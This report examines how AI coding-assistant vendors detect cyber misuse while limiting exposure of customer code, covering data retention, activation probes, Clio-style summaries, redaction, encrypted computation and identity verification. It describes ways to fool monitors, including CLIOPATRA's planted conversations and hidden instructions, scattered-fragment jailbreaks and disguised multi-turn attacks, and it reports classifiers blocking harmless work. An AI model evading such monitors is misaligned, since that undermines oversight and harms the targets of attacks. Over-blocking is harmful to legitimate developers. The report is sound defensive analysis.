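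Staff cost much more. Help Net Security told security chiefs at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. A company that already has a round-the-clock security desk can feed Safety Cases into the software it uses for other alerts. A smaller company would have to either hire a monitoring service, giving another outsider access to its code, or let alerts wait until morning.

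According to CBINEWS, Gogia warned that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigating to the customer instead of removing it, and that PSP isn't meant to serve as a company's forensic record. If an investigation might outlast the monitoring window, the company needs to copy the relevant records elsewhere before they expire.

### Could a court reach the customer's archive?

A vendor can look for misuse in records that the customer holds. In American civil lawsuits, though, each side can demand relevant documents in the other's possession, custody or control, and an archive in a company's own cloud account clearly qualifies. Under ordinary ZDR, the vendor has no conversations to hand over, and the company may have only the transcripts on its developers' machines. EFS and PSP, by contrast, create a central, searchable archive of what every developer asked and what the assistant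 answered.

Suppose a competitor accuses the payroll company of copying its software. The competitor's lawyers might ask for every session in which a developer mentioned the competitor's product. The archive could clear the company by showing how its developers wrote the code, or it could show that a developer asked the assistant to imitate one of the competitor's features. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant records, so an archive meant to keep records for 30 days could grow for years.

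A customer that holds its own records gains some control over legal demands for them. Such a demand would normally go to the customer, who could object or ask the court to limit who sees the code. By contrast, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs in 2025, the affected API customers were not parties to the case.

Someone suing the vendor might still try to obtain these records from it. They could argue that the vendor controls its customers' archives if its software can decrypt them. The vendor would reply that its contracts let it use that access only for monitoring. There is no known ruling on this question. A customer can strengthen its position with a contract that gives the vendor no right to copy or demand the records.

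In Europe, an employer that holds the archive also takes on the duties to employees described earlier. The employer now decides where the data is stored and who may open it, so it would find it harder to argue that only the vendor is monitoring its developers.

### How customers can check the system

An outside auditor of EFS or PSP would need to check separately whether the system catches attacks and whether it reveals only what the vendor promised, because a system could do one without the other. Gogia considers PSP feasible, since the security industry has relied on derived signals for a generation, and sees verification as the hard part.

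In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Their scope is broad enough to include PSP. An assessment of PSP would be most useful if it reported how many staged attacks the system detected, how many it missed and what OpenAI's staff could see after each alert.

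A privacy audit would check different things, such as whether the vendor deletes its temporary copy after the transfer, whether any engineer can use the scanner's access to read a customer's records, and who approves changes to what alerts contain. For Amazon Bedrock, the auditor would also have to examine Amazon.

Customers can do some testing themselves. A security team could stage a harmless attack on a dummy system, spread it over several sessions and days, and see whether an alert arrives. It would want the vendor's permission first, because the vendor might otherwise suspend the account. The team could also delete a few stored records to see whether the vendor notices, and check the logs of its encryption key for activity it can't explain.

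A company can also screen prompts on its own server, using Anthropic's inference hooks. It can then check for things a vendor wouldn't know to look for, such as the names of secret projects or code that a client has forbidden it to share. Such a screen reflects the customer's priorities, so it can complement the vendor's monitoring but can't replace it. A criminal customer would leave it off, and a screen that reads one prompt at a time would miss attacks spread slowly over many prompts.

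## Which technical methods can detect misuse while exposing less code?

Keeping records in the customer's storage changes who holds the code, but the vendor's software still reads all of it. Other methods keep a smaller record or restrict what the reading software can pass on. Of these, the most developed method for detecting hacking uses classifiers that read a model's internal calculations as it works. In tests published in 2026, the classifiers caught most attacks at low cost, and the vendor needs to keep only a score. The vendor can use that score to stop an attack, but an investigator can learn very little from it about what the attacker did.

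### One session, three records

Suppose a developer at a payments company asks an agent to check whether the refund service can pay the same refund twice. The agent reads the refund code and the company's private rules for spotting fraud. It then writes a script that sends two simultaneous requests and uses an access key to run it against a server, and both refunds go through.

This could be a security test or a theft. Instead of the full text, the vendor could keep one of three records:

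- **A score:** 0.83 for hacking, with the account and the time.
- **A summary:** "The user had the assistant find and exploit a timing flaw in a payment company's refund service."
- **A redacted transcript:** the whole session, with names, the access key and server addresses replaced by labels such as KEY and SERVER.

| Record | What a competitor could learn from it | What an investigator could establish |
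|---|---|---|
| Score | The company did something that resembled hacking that day | The account deserves a closer look |
| Summary | The refund service has had a timing flaw | The kind of activity, but not whose server it was or whether the owner agreed |
| Redacted transcript | How refunds work, the fraud rules and the exact flaw | Each step the agent took and that the attack worked, but not whose server it was |

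The redacted transcript is a poor compromise here. It hides the server address, which could show whether the company was testing its own system, but leaves visible the fraud rules, which a competitor would most like to read. A better filter would replace the address with a label such as "the customer's own test server", but it would need a list of the customer's servers.

### Keeping a score or a summary

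A classifier score takes up a few bytes, while a typical Copilot session stored in full takes up about 4 MB. Anthropic keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so at least one vendor uses this method for coding traffic. A vendor can add up scores across sessions but can't revise them when it builds a better classifier.

Another small record is a hash, the short text fingerprint described earlier. As of June 2026, Anthropic temporarily stored hashes of prompts from ZDR customers who used prompt caching, to recognise text it had already processed. A vendor could also use hashes to recognise a known attack script, but an attacker could defeat an exact match by changing one character. Hashes can also expose short texts, such as weak passwords, because anyone who guesses the text can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the stored hash.

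Summaries give an investigator more information, and language models write them fairly accurately. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described a tool that Anthropic built to analyse conversations in bulk. They checked 200 of its summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. This is a concern for coding sessions, which are often long. The model also rated how worrying each conversation was, and its ranking agreed well with the human one (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

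Summarising is cheap. Anthropic's tool cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations, but those averaged only 1,000 tokens. A typical Copilot request contains 68,000 tokens and would cost about 1.7 cents to read at the same 2024 price. A company whose developers run 5,000 sessions a day would pay about $85 a day for summarising.

An attacker can also try to control what the summary says. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz used hidden instructions to make a local copy of Anthropic's tool describe medical conversations as requests to "write a paper" about covid-19 and a disease. They were trying to extract private data, but a hacker could use the same method to make a break-in look like routine maintenance. A vendor that had kept only the summary could not check it against the original text.

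### Reading the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise misuse in these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the check adds little work. The vendor should discard the activations afterwards because they may reveal much of the text.

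Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to read the text. The table compares the paper's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to look for hacking requests.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
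|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless coding prompts with very long context flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe did as well as the language model on plain attacks but much worse on gradual and disguised ones, which a careful attacker would choose. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues add that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

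Those probes checked only what users sent. Reflection AI, an American company, built one that also monitors what an agent does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' sessions. It updates a small internal state with every token, so each score also reflects earlier parts of the session. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text classifier based on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

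That comparison favours the probe, because the same automated labelling process produced both its training data and the test answers. On a separate set of single requests written by other researchers, the text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The probe did raise few false alarms in ordinary programming, flagging 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions (0.56%) from the SWE-chat collection described earlier. The text classifiers each flagged between zero and three, though they scored each session as a whole instead of token by token.

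Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past the safeguards of Beam, Reflection AI's model. When attacks flagged by the probe were counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks tested, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The attacking software had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn to avoid it.

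Running the probe on the same four GPUs as the model reduced output by 4.8% with 64 users and lengthened the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that runs probes inside live model servers, so other companies don't have to build their own from scratch. It can stop a reply before the next token, or run the probe in parallel so the user doesn't have to wait.

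Because the probe scores every token, it can show which part of a session triggered the alarm. In one simulated session, a user asked an agent to list the contents of a billing system and then to destroy them, presenting this as routine closure work. The probe flagged the destructive request and the resulting command but not the earlier inventory. A vendor could therefore keep only the flagged passage, whereas Anthropic's current terms let the company keep the whole session.

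Probes still depend on someone reading text beforehand. Reflection AI's training set contained 2.1 billion tokens, and about half of its conversations came from real use. A vendor that stores no business code has to train on invented sessions, consumer traffic or material it buys, so its probes may miss patterns that occur only in business code. Each probe is also tied to one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether a probe stays reliable after routine model updates. A vendor that releases a new model every few months would have to keep checking its probes and might have to retrain them.

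Anthropic has also tested probes on live traffic to detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language model. This system used one-fortieth as much compute as one that ran a language model on every exchange, and it flagged only 0.05% of traffic. Those figures may not hold for hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests look much more alike.

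In one attack from the same research, red-teamers (people hired to defeat the safeguards) scattered the words of a forbidden question across functions in a codebase and told the model to put them together. A classifier that reads only the prompt could miss the question. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the reply together with the prompt, because the model often reassembles the fragments as it answers.

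### Removing keys and personal data before storage

Redaction software looks for sensitive strings in a text and replaces them before the vendor stores it. Simple versions search for known formats, such as the fixed opening characters of a cloud provider's access keys. Newer ones use a language model to judge from context whether a string is sensitive, so they can also find a name in an error message or a password in a comment.

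OpenAI released such a model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), the filter finds names, dates, account numbers, email addresses and passwords, and customers can train it to find other kinds of data. OpenAI uses a version internally to reduce the data it handles, but has not said whether that includes abuse-monitoring logs of coding traffic. The company warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and isn't "an anonymization tool".

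Redaction is most useful for access keys, which an investigator rarely needs to see. But if a month's log contains 200 working keys, a filter that finds 95% of them still leaves ten, any one of which may be enough for a thief.

Instructing a model to leave out private details is even less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues had Claude Haiku 3 summarise 100 invented medical conversations using the instructions from Anthropic's tool, which tell it to omit identifying information. The person's illness still appeared in 49% of the summaries. Part of the problem was that the instructions listed names and addresses as details to remove, but not illnesses.

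The same problem is worse for source code. A filter can recognise a key by its shape, but a fraud rule such as `if refunds_today > 3` looks like any other line of code. Only the company can say which lines its competitors would find valuable, and a filter that removed all of them would leave an investigator with very little to read.

### Clio and its successors

A vendor can also study many conversations together and let its staff see only the patterns. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries, and has a model write a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then rates the descriptions for privacy, and Clio removes any that contain private information.

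Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text from 1 (identifies a single person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and they considered 3 or higher acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summarising step. Almost all the final group descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The model had rated 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

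Clio can reveal abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. It found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned.

The same design makes a lone attacker hard to find. If a group needs at least 50 conversations, Clio either drops a hacker's 20 unusual sessions or puts them in a larger group, such as "debug network software". Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. The privacy audit's figures for the final descriptions don't apply in this mode. Anthropic also excludes trusted organisations with zero data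 retention (ZDR) from this use of Clio.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun using it for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which the tool analysed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026 for METR, a non-profit evaluator. The developers had consumer accounts and had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The pilot included no business customers, so it offers little evidence on how well the tool protects a company's code.

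Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published results of all three studies in the pilot. The team identified no users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a private tool could be exposed this way, since many unrelated people would have to be using it. That is reasonable for a published study with large groups, but a vendor looking for misuse at one company would work with small groups, in which the company's internal tools could easily appear.

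*CLIOPATRA* tests a more aggressive attack. If the minimum group size is 50, an attacker can plant 49 nearly identical conversations that resemble the target's. If the tool groups them with the real one, the group meets the minimum, and hidden instructions in the fakes make the tool describe the target's secret. In a coding version, Annamalai and colleagues recovered access keys from 56 of 100 invented conversations. The attacker needed to know only the company's name and the type of app.

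This result probably overstates the danger to real code, because the invented conversations included instructions to reproduce the key exactly and the test mixed them with only 1,000 others. In the medical version, the attack's success rate with Claude models fell to 2% when the tool analysed 100,000 conversations. However, in a separate test, the final privacy check flagged none of 163 descriptions that had leaked a patient's illness.

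Anthropic replies that planting conversations is impractical, because outsiders don't know when a study will run and the tool reads only a random sample. Misuse monitoring would lose the protection of sampling, since a monitor that skipped most of the traffic would miss most attacks. But a vendor has no reason to publish what its misuse monitor finds, so the attacker would also need access to the results.

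Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a series of filters. It adds random noise so that any result is almost as likely with a particular conversation in the data as without it:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Annamalai and colleagues repeated their medical attack on Urania, a research system similar to Clio that has this guarantee. With ε = 25, 48% of the illnesses the attacker extracted from the version using Claude models were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. That setting gives very weak privacy, since e^25 is about 72 billion. Even so, the noise made the results noticeably less useful. A strong guarantee also conflicts with misuse monitoring at a more basic level, because it makes the result look almost the same whether or not any one conversation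 took place, which hides a single attack as thoroughly as a customer's code.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a customer check which program will read its data before handing over the key. Applied to misuse scanning, it would work in five steps:

1. The customer stores its sessions in encrypted form.
2. The vendor loads the scanning program into a protected area of a processor, whose memory the machine's operator can't read.
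3. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it has approved.
5. If they match, the customer's system releases the decryption key to that program alone.

Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. They would address the earlier problem of a scanner that changes after inspection. A changed program has a different hash, so the customer's system would not give it the key.

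Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is harmless. If the vendor published the scanner's code, customers could inspect it, but so could attackers looking for gaps. Alternatively, an outside auditor could inspect the code in confidence and publish only the hash of the approved version. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such protected areas, for example by measuring how long operations take or by tampering with the hardware.

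The extra encryption slows processing somewhat, and the service is harder to run because engineers can't look inside when something breaks. In the talk mentioned earlier, Tetali lists operational trade-offs and the question of whom to trust among the difficulties, and calls the field "an open area of exploration". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it checks coding traffic this way.

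Fully protecting code that the customer would otherwise send unprotected would require running both the scanner and the model in a protected area. The model has to process the prompt, so if it runs on ordinary servers, the vendor can still read the code there.

### Screening on the developer's machine

A small classifier can check a session before anything leaves the developer's machine. It could block a forbidden request or remove access keys. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on the device, according to Bloomberg Law, so unredacted text can stay there.

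Removing a key locally doesn't have to break the assistant, because the model rarely needs the key itself. The program on the developer's machine could replace the key with a label in everything it sends, then put the real key back before running any command from the model that contains the label. This doesn't work for the refund code, because the model can't find a flaw in code it hasn't seen.

Local screening suits an employer that wants to prevent leaks or careless mistakes, and it can cover every vendor the employer's developers use. It is weak against deliberate misuse. Someone with a stolen key can send requests to the vendor from another machine that doesn't run the filter. A hacker can also copy the filter and test thousands of variations of a request offline until one passes, without alerting anyone.

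The vendor can't rely on a misuse score computed on the customer's machine, because a modified program could always report zero. Local screening also can't use activation probes, because the activations exist only on the vendor's servers. So local screening can reduce what the vendor receives, but the vendor still needs its own check.

### Computing on encrypted data

Some forms of encryption allow a computer to calculate with numbers it can't read. In one well-known scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces the encrypted sum:

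Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

A vendor could use this to combine weak signals. In the earlier calculation, each independent suspicious request doubled the odds of misuse, so the vendor needs only a count to update the odds. The customer's software could encrypt a 1 for each suspicious session and a 0 for every other session. The vendor could then add the encrypted numbers without learning which sessions were suspicious. A total of 17 would mean that misuse was slightly more likely than not.

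Someone then has to decrypt the total. If only the customer has the key, a criminal customer can lie about the result, and if the vendor has it, the vendor could also decrypt the individual numbers. They could split the key so that decryption requires both of them, but a criminal could refuse to take part. The method also depends on the customer's software producing accurate numbers, so it has the same weakness as local screening.

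A related method, private set intersection, could help detect attacks spread across several customers. It lets two parties find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest. For example, two companies could discover that thieves using their accounts had attacked the same hospital, without either revealing its other records. They would first need software to extract the targets' names from the sessions.

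More powerful schemes can run any program on encrypted data, including, in principle, a language model. But they require so much more computation that they are impractical for prompts of 68,000 tokens. No major vendor has announced that it uses encrypted computation to check coding traffic for misuse.

### Some program still has to read the code

All of these methods need a program to read the session, or data computed from it, to detect misuse. They differ in who controls that program, who can inspect it, and what information it can pass on.

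| Method | Who controls the program that reads the code | Who can inspect it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score or summary | The vendor | The vendor and any auditor it admits | A number or a sentence |
| Activation probe | The vendor | The vendor and any auditor it admits | A score, perhaps with the flagged passage |
| Redaction before storage | The vendor | Anyone, if the filter is public | Most of the transcript |
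| Clio-style analysis | The vendor | The vendor and any auditor it admits | Descriptions of groups, or leads to accounts in safety work |
| Confidential computing | The vendor writes it; the customer can refuse it | Whoever approves the hash | Whatever the approved program allows |
| Screening on the developer's machine | The employer or developer | The same people, and attackers with a copy | Cleaned text or a score |
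| Encrypted computation | The customer, whose software prepares the numbers | The customer | Encrypted values |

A strict limit on output protects the customer even if the program is faulty or an intruder takes it over. Suppose an alert can contain only one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, much like the alerts OpenAI receives under Private Safety Processing (PSP). That makes 32 possible alerts, so each carries at most five bits of information. A random key of 24 letters and digits contains about 124 bits and would fit in a one-sentence summary. With these alerts, leaving aside hidden signals such as their timing, an intruder would need at least 25 to send out the key and thousands to send out a single source file.

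The same limit restricts the investigator, since five bits can't name a victim whom the vendor ought to warn.

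## How often is legitimate work flagged, and can checks on customers' identity help?

An alert that includes almost no code gives reviewers almost no evidence, so someone often has to read the session to find out whether the alert was right. Nearly all developers are honest, so most of the sessions reviewers read will be legitimate even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes. Anthropic has published figures on how often its safeguards interrupt work, but they don't separate correct interruptions from mistaken ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also check the identity and purpose of customers who do security work. Customers who pass these checks avoid many blocks, but Anthropic usually requires them to accept data retention, and small firms may not qualify for the access they need.

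### Permission rarely shows in the code

In the refund example, a thief and a hired tester could write the same script. The difference is whether the server's owner agreed to the test, which the code doesn't normally show. A tester can say in the prompt that the owner agreed, but a thief can make the same claim.

When Fable 5 returned to general sale in July, Anthropic described how its classifiers should treat four categories of hacking-related work. "Dual use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do.

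| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
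| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Fable 5's classifiers block both kinds of work because they can't determine who is doing it or whether it's authorized.

In a document on Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking an authorised penetration tester counts as correct even though the tester's work is legitimate, so a vendor could block every security firm it serves and still report a false-positive rate of zero.

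Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wider margin catches more attacks but interrupts more honest work, and Anthropic made Fable 5's much wider than any earlier model's. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much.

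### What the published block rates count

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The figure covers hacking, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, and it includes attacks that the safeguards were right to stop. Mistaken blocks therefore affected less than 5% of sessions on average, perhaps far less. But the average covers all Fable users, so the rate for programmers alone could have been higher.

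The share of sessions flagged can also be much higher than the share of requests flagged. If each session has 15 requests, and each request has an independent 0.34% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions will be interrupted at least once.

The later figures are relative declines. Axios reported that Fable 5.1 made about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* described a 60% reduction in false positives. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks. For Fable 5.2, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing found about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks.

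If both 60% declines measured the same thing, Fable 5.2 would have about 16% as many cybersecurity blocks as the version that Anthropic compared with Fable 5.1. That would be a large improvement for developers, but they can't tell how many blocks remain without knowing the starting rate. Fewer blocks could also mean more missed attacks, though Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's.

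Some of the early flags were obvious mistakes. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, said Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, also a security veteran, reported that asking for "secure code" set off the safeguards. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that Claude Code flagged the single word "hello" in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code sends before the user's message.

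A developer can therefore be flagged without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic warns that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. In the bug fix described earlier, nearly all the text that could have triggered a classifier came from files, tool output and standing instructions.

Researchers have to test a classifier on sessions they already know to be harmless to measure how often it flags legitimate work by mistake. Reflection AI did this with the activation probe described earlier. OpenAI promises "reduced refusals" to approved security customers on its help page, but the page gives no rates to compare with Anthropic's.

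In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic should cut the 5% flag rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests aren't malicious. But he also pointed out that a customer who rejects Fable over these interruptions would be using Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good defence of a cautious classifier if a flag only switches the model, but a weaker one if the flag also lets the vendor store the session for longer or show it to a reviewer. None of these published rates measures how many sessions people read.

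### How many innocent sessions would people read?

A hypothetical example shows why a low error rate can still expose a lot of private code. Out of 1,000,000 sessions, 10 are malicious. A classifier catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The classifier flags about 111 legitimate sessions for every one that involves misuse. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags only one legitimate session in a thousand.

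The vendor could then add a second automated stage that keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones.

| Sessions | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the first classifier | 9 | About 1,000 |
| After the second stage | About 8 | About 10 |

Reviewers would now read about 18 sessions instead of 1,009, and nearly half of them would be real attacks. If each session contains 68,000 tokens, the length of a typical Copilot request, reviewers would read less than 3 MB of innocent customers' text, down from about 270 MB. The vendor would also miss about one more attack.

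The second stage saves more work at the scale of a real service. Liu and colleagues counted 13.5 million Copilot sessions in one week. With the same hypothetical rates and 15 minutes per review, one classifier would create work for about 85 full-time reviewers, and adding the second stage would reduce that to two.

These results depend heavily on both error rates. If the first classifier wrongly flagged 0.56% of innocent sessions, as Reflection AI's probe did, it would flag about 5,600, and 56 would remain after the second stage. The assumption that the second stage removes 99% of false flags is more doubtful, because it requires that stage to recognise what confused the first. A language model can easily identify "hello" as harmless, but it can't verify that a hospital agreed to a penetration test. If the second stage removed only half of the original 1,000 false flags, reviewers would still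 read 500 innocent sessions.

False flags also wouldn't fall evenly on customers. If security work made up 1% of sessions and caused all of the false flags, the classifier would flag one in ten security sessions. A security team running 100 sessions a day would have ten flagged every day, while a payroll company might never have any. Reviewers would mostly read exploits and descriptions of unpatched flaws, and they still couldn't tell from the text whether the system's owner had agreed to the work.

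### How verification changes the odds

A vendor can get some of this missing information without reading customers' code by checking their identity and purpose in advance. In the earlier calculation, there were 100 authorised testers for every attacker, and their requests looked the same. If all the testers pass a check that only one attacker in ten can get through, the odds that a verified account belongs to an attacker fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. The vendor can relax its safeguards for verified accounts. It can also be much more suspicious of an unverified account that does the same work, because all the honest testers have been verified.

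The second benefit depends on how many honest testers can pass verification, and it disappears if many stay unverified. If only half of honest testers join the programme, about 56 remain outside it for every attacker. Blocking all unverified accounts would then mostly stop legitimate work, and reading their sessions would mostly expose innocent customers.

### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

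Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak Trusted Access. It began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, and later gained tiers for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The table gives the terms as of about 1 December 2026.

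| Tier | Who can apply | What the vendor asks for | What approval unlocks | Zero data retention (ZDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure logins | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Only with an exemption |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of skill, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Only with an exemption |
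| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a review with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Only with an exemption |
| OpenAI, Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity checks and the intended use | Fewer refusals on some models | Decided separately |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Details of the organisation, its skills and its planned work | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised ones | Decided separately |

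Approved customers still face limits. Anthropic's email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one customer received in September, restricted the approval to the uses the customer had described. It warned of "ongoing monitoring" and said that Anthropic could withdraw the approval. Mass data theft and servers for controlling hacked machines remained prohibited.

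Anthropic's programme has gradually opened to companies with zero data retention (ZDR). In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* said organisations with ZDR were not eligible. By July, Anthropic was telling API customers they could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. In August, *Cyber Safeguards*, from the coding tool Cursor, told users that ZDR was off for requests to Claude models with verified access. Anthropic now lets an organisation combine verification and ZDR if it has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos, but only for the organisation's internal work.

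Everyone else in the programme has to accept retention. Anthropic also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support such review, so verified access there is open only to exempt organisations. For most of these customers, the identity check replaces blocking, but people may still read their code. A company that gives up ZDR to join exposes more of its code than before.

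Approval for Daybreak doesn't give a customer zero data retention (ZDR), and a customer who already has ZDR can apply for Daybreak. A project with ZDR must also set up Private Safety Processing (PSP) before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Access for these projects therefore combines identity checks with automated monitoring, and OpenAI's staff don't have to read the code. This is the closest either programme comes to replacing human review with identity checks.

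Neither company's description of its programme includes results. OpenAI says in its application form that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk alongside other safeguards (OpenAI). To judge the programmes, an outsider would need to know how many verified accounts the companies had removed for misuse, and how often the same customers were mistakenly blocked before and after approval. Anthropic insists on monitoring verified customers, which suggests that it doesn't consider an identity check sufficient.

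### Stolen accounts and dishonest employees

Identity checks establish who owns an account, but someone else may be using it. Verified customers have weaker safeguards on their accounts than ordinary customers do, so an API key stolen from one is more useful to an attacker.

The vendors try to reduce this risk by making credentials harder to steal and shorter-lived. Anthropic's Defense tier currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for three weeks, which this limit would have prevented unless the attacker could also steal the replacement. From 15 December 2026, the tier will stop accepting static keys and will require logins that a fake website can't capture. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so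 a copied key alone isn't enough.

Someone who controls an employee's computer can still get past most of these measures, because the requests come from the right machine and network. The vendor or the customer can detect this only by noticing that the work itself has changed.

The approved purpose makes this easier. A classifier that is given a team's approved purpose, such as analysing malware, can flag the team for testing passwords at a hospital, even if another verified customer could do that legitimately. Neither vendor's programme documents describe comparing customers' activity with their approved purposes, but both vendors already collect the descriptions they would need.

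A dishonest employee is harder to stop than a thief, because the employee has passed the checks and may be an expert in the techniques that approval unlocks. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for background checks and for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also limits the number of users and lets administrators give each team a different tier. These rules reduce the number of people who could misuse the access. But Anthropic relies on the organisation to attest to its own controls, and the programme's rules don't require the organisation to send proof of permission before each test.

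The employer is better placed to catch such a person, because it can check a flagged session against its own schedule of approved tests.

### Small firms and independent researchers

An independent security researcher can join Anthropic's Defense tier with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. That tier includes Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, and allows the researcher to confirm a vulnerability. It doesn't allow exploit development or penetration testing, which are open only to organisations.

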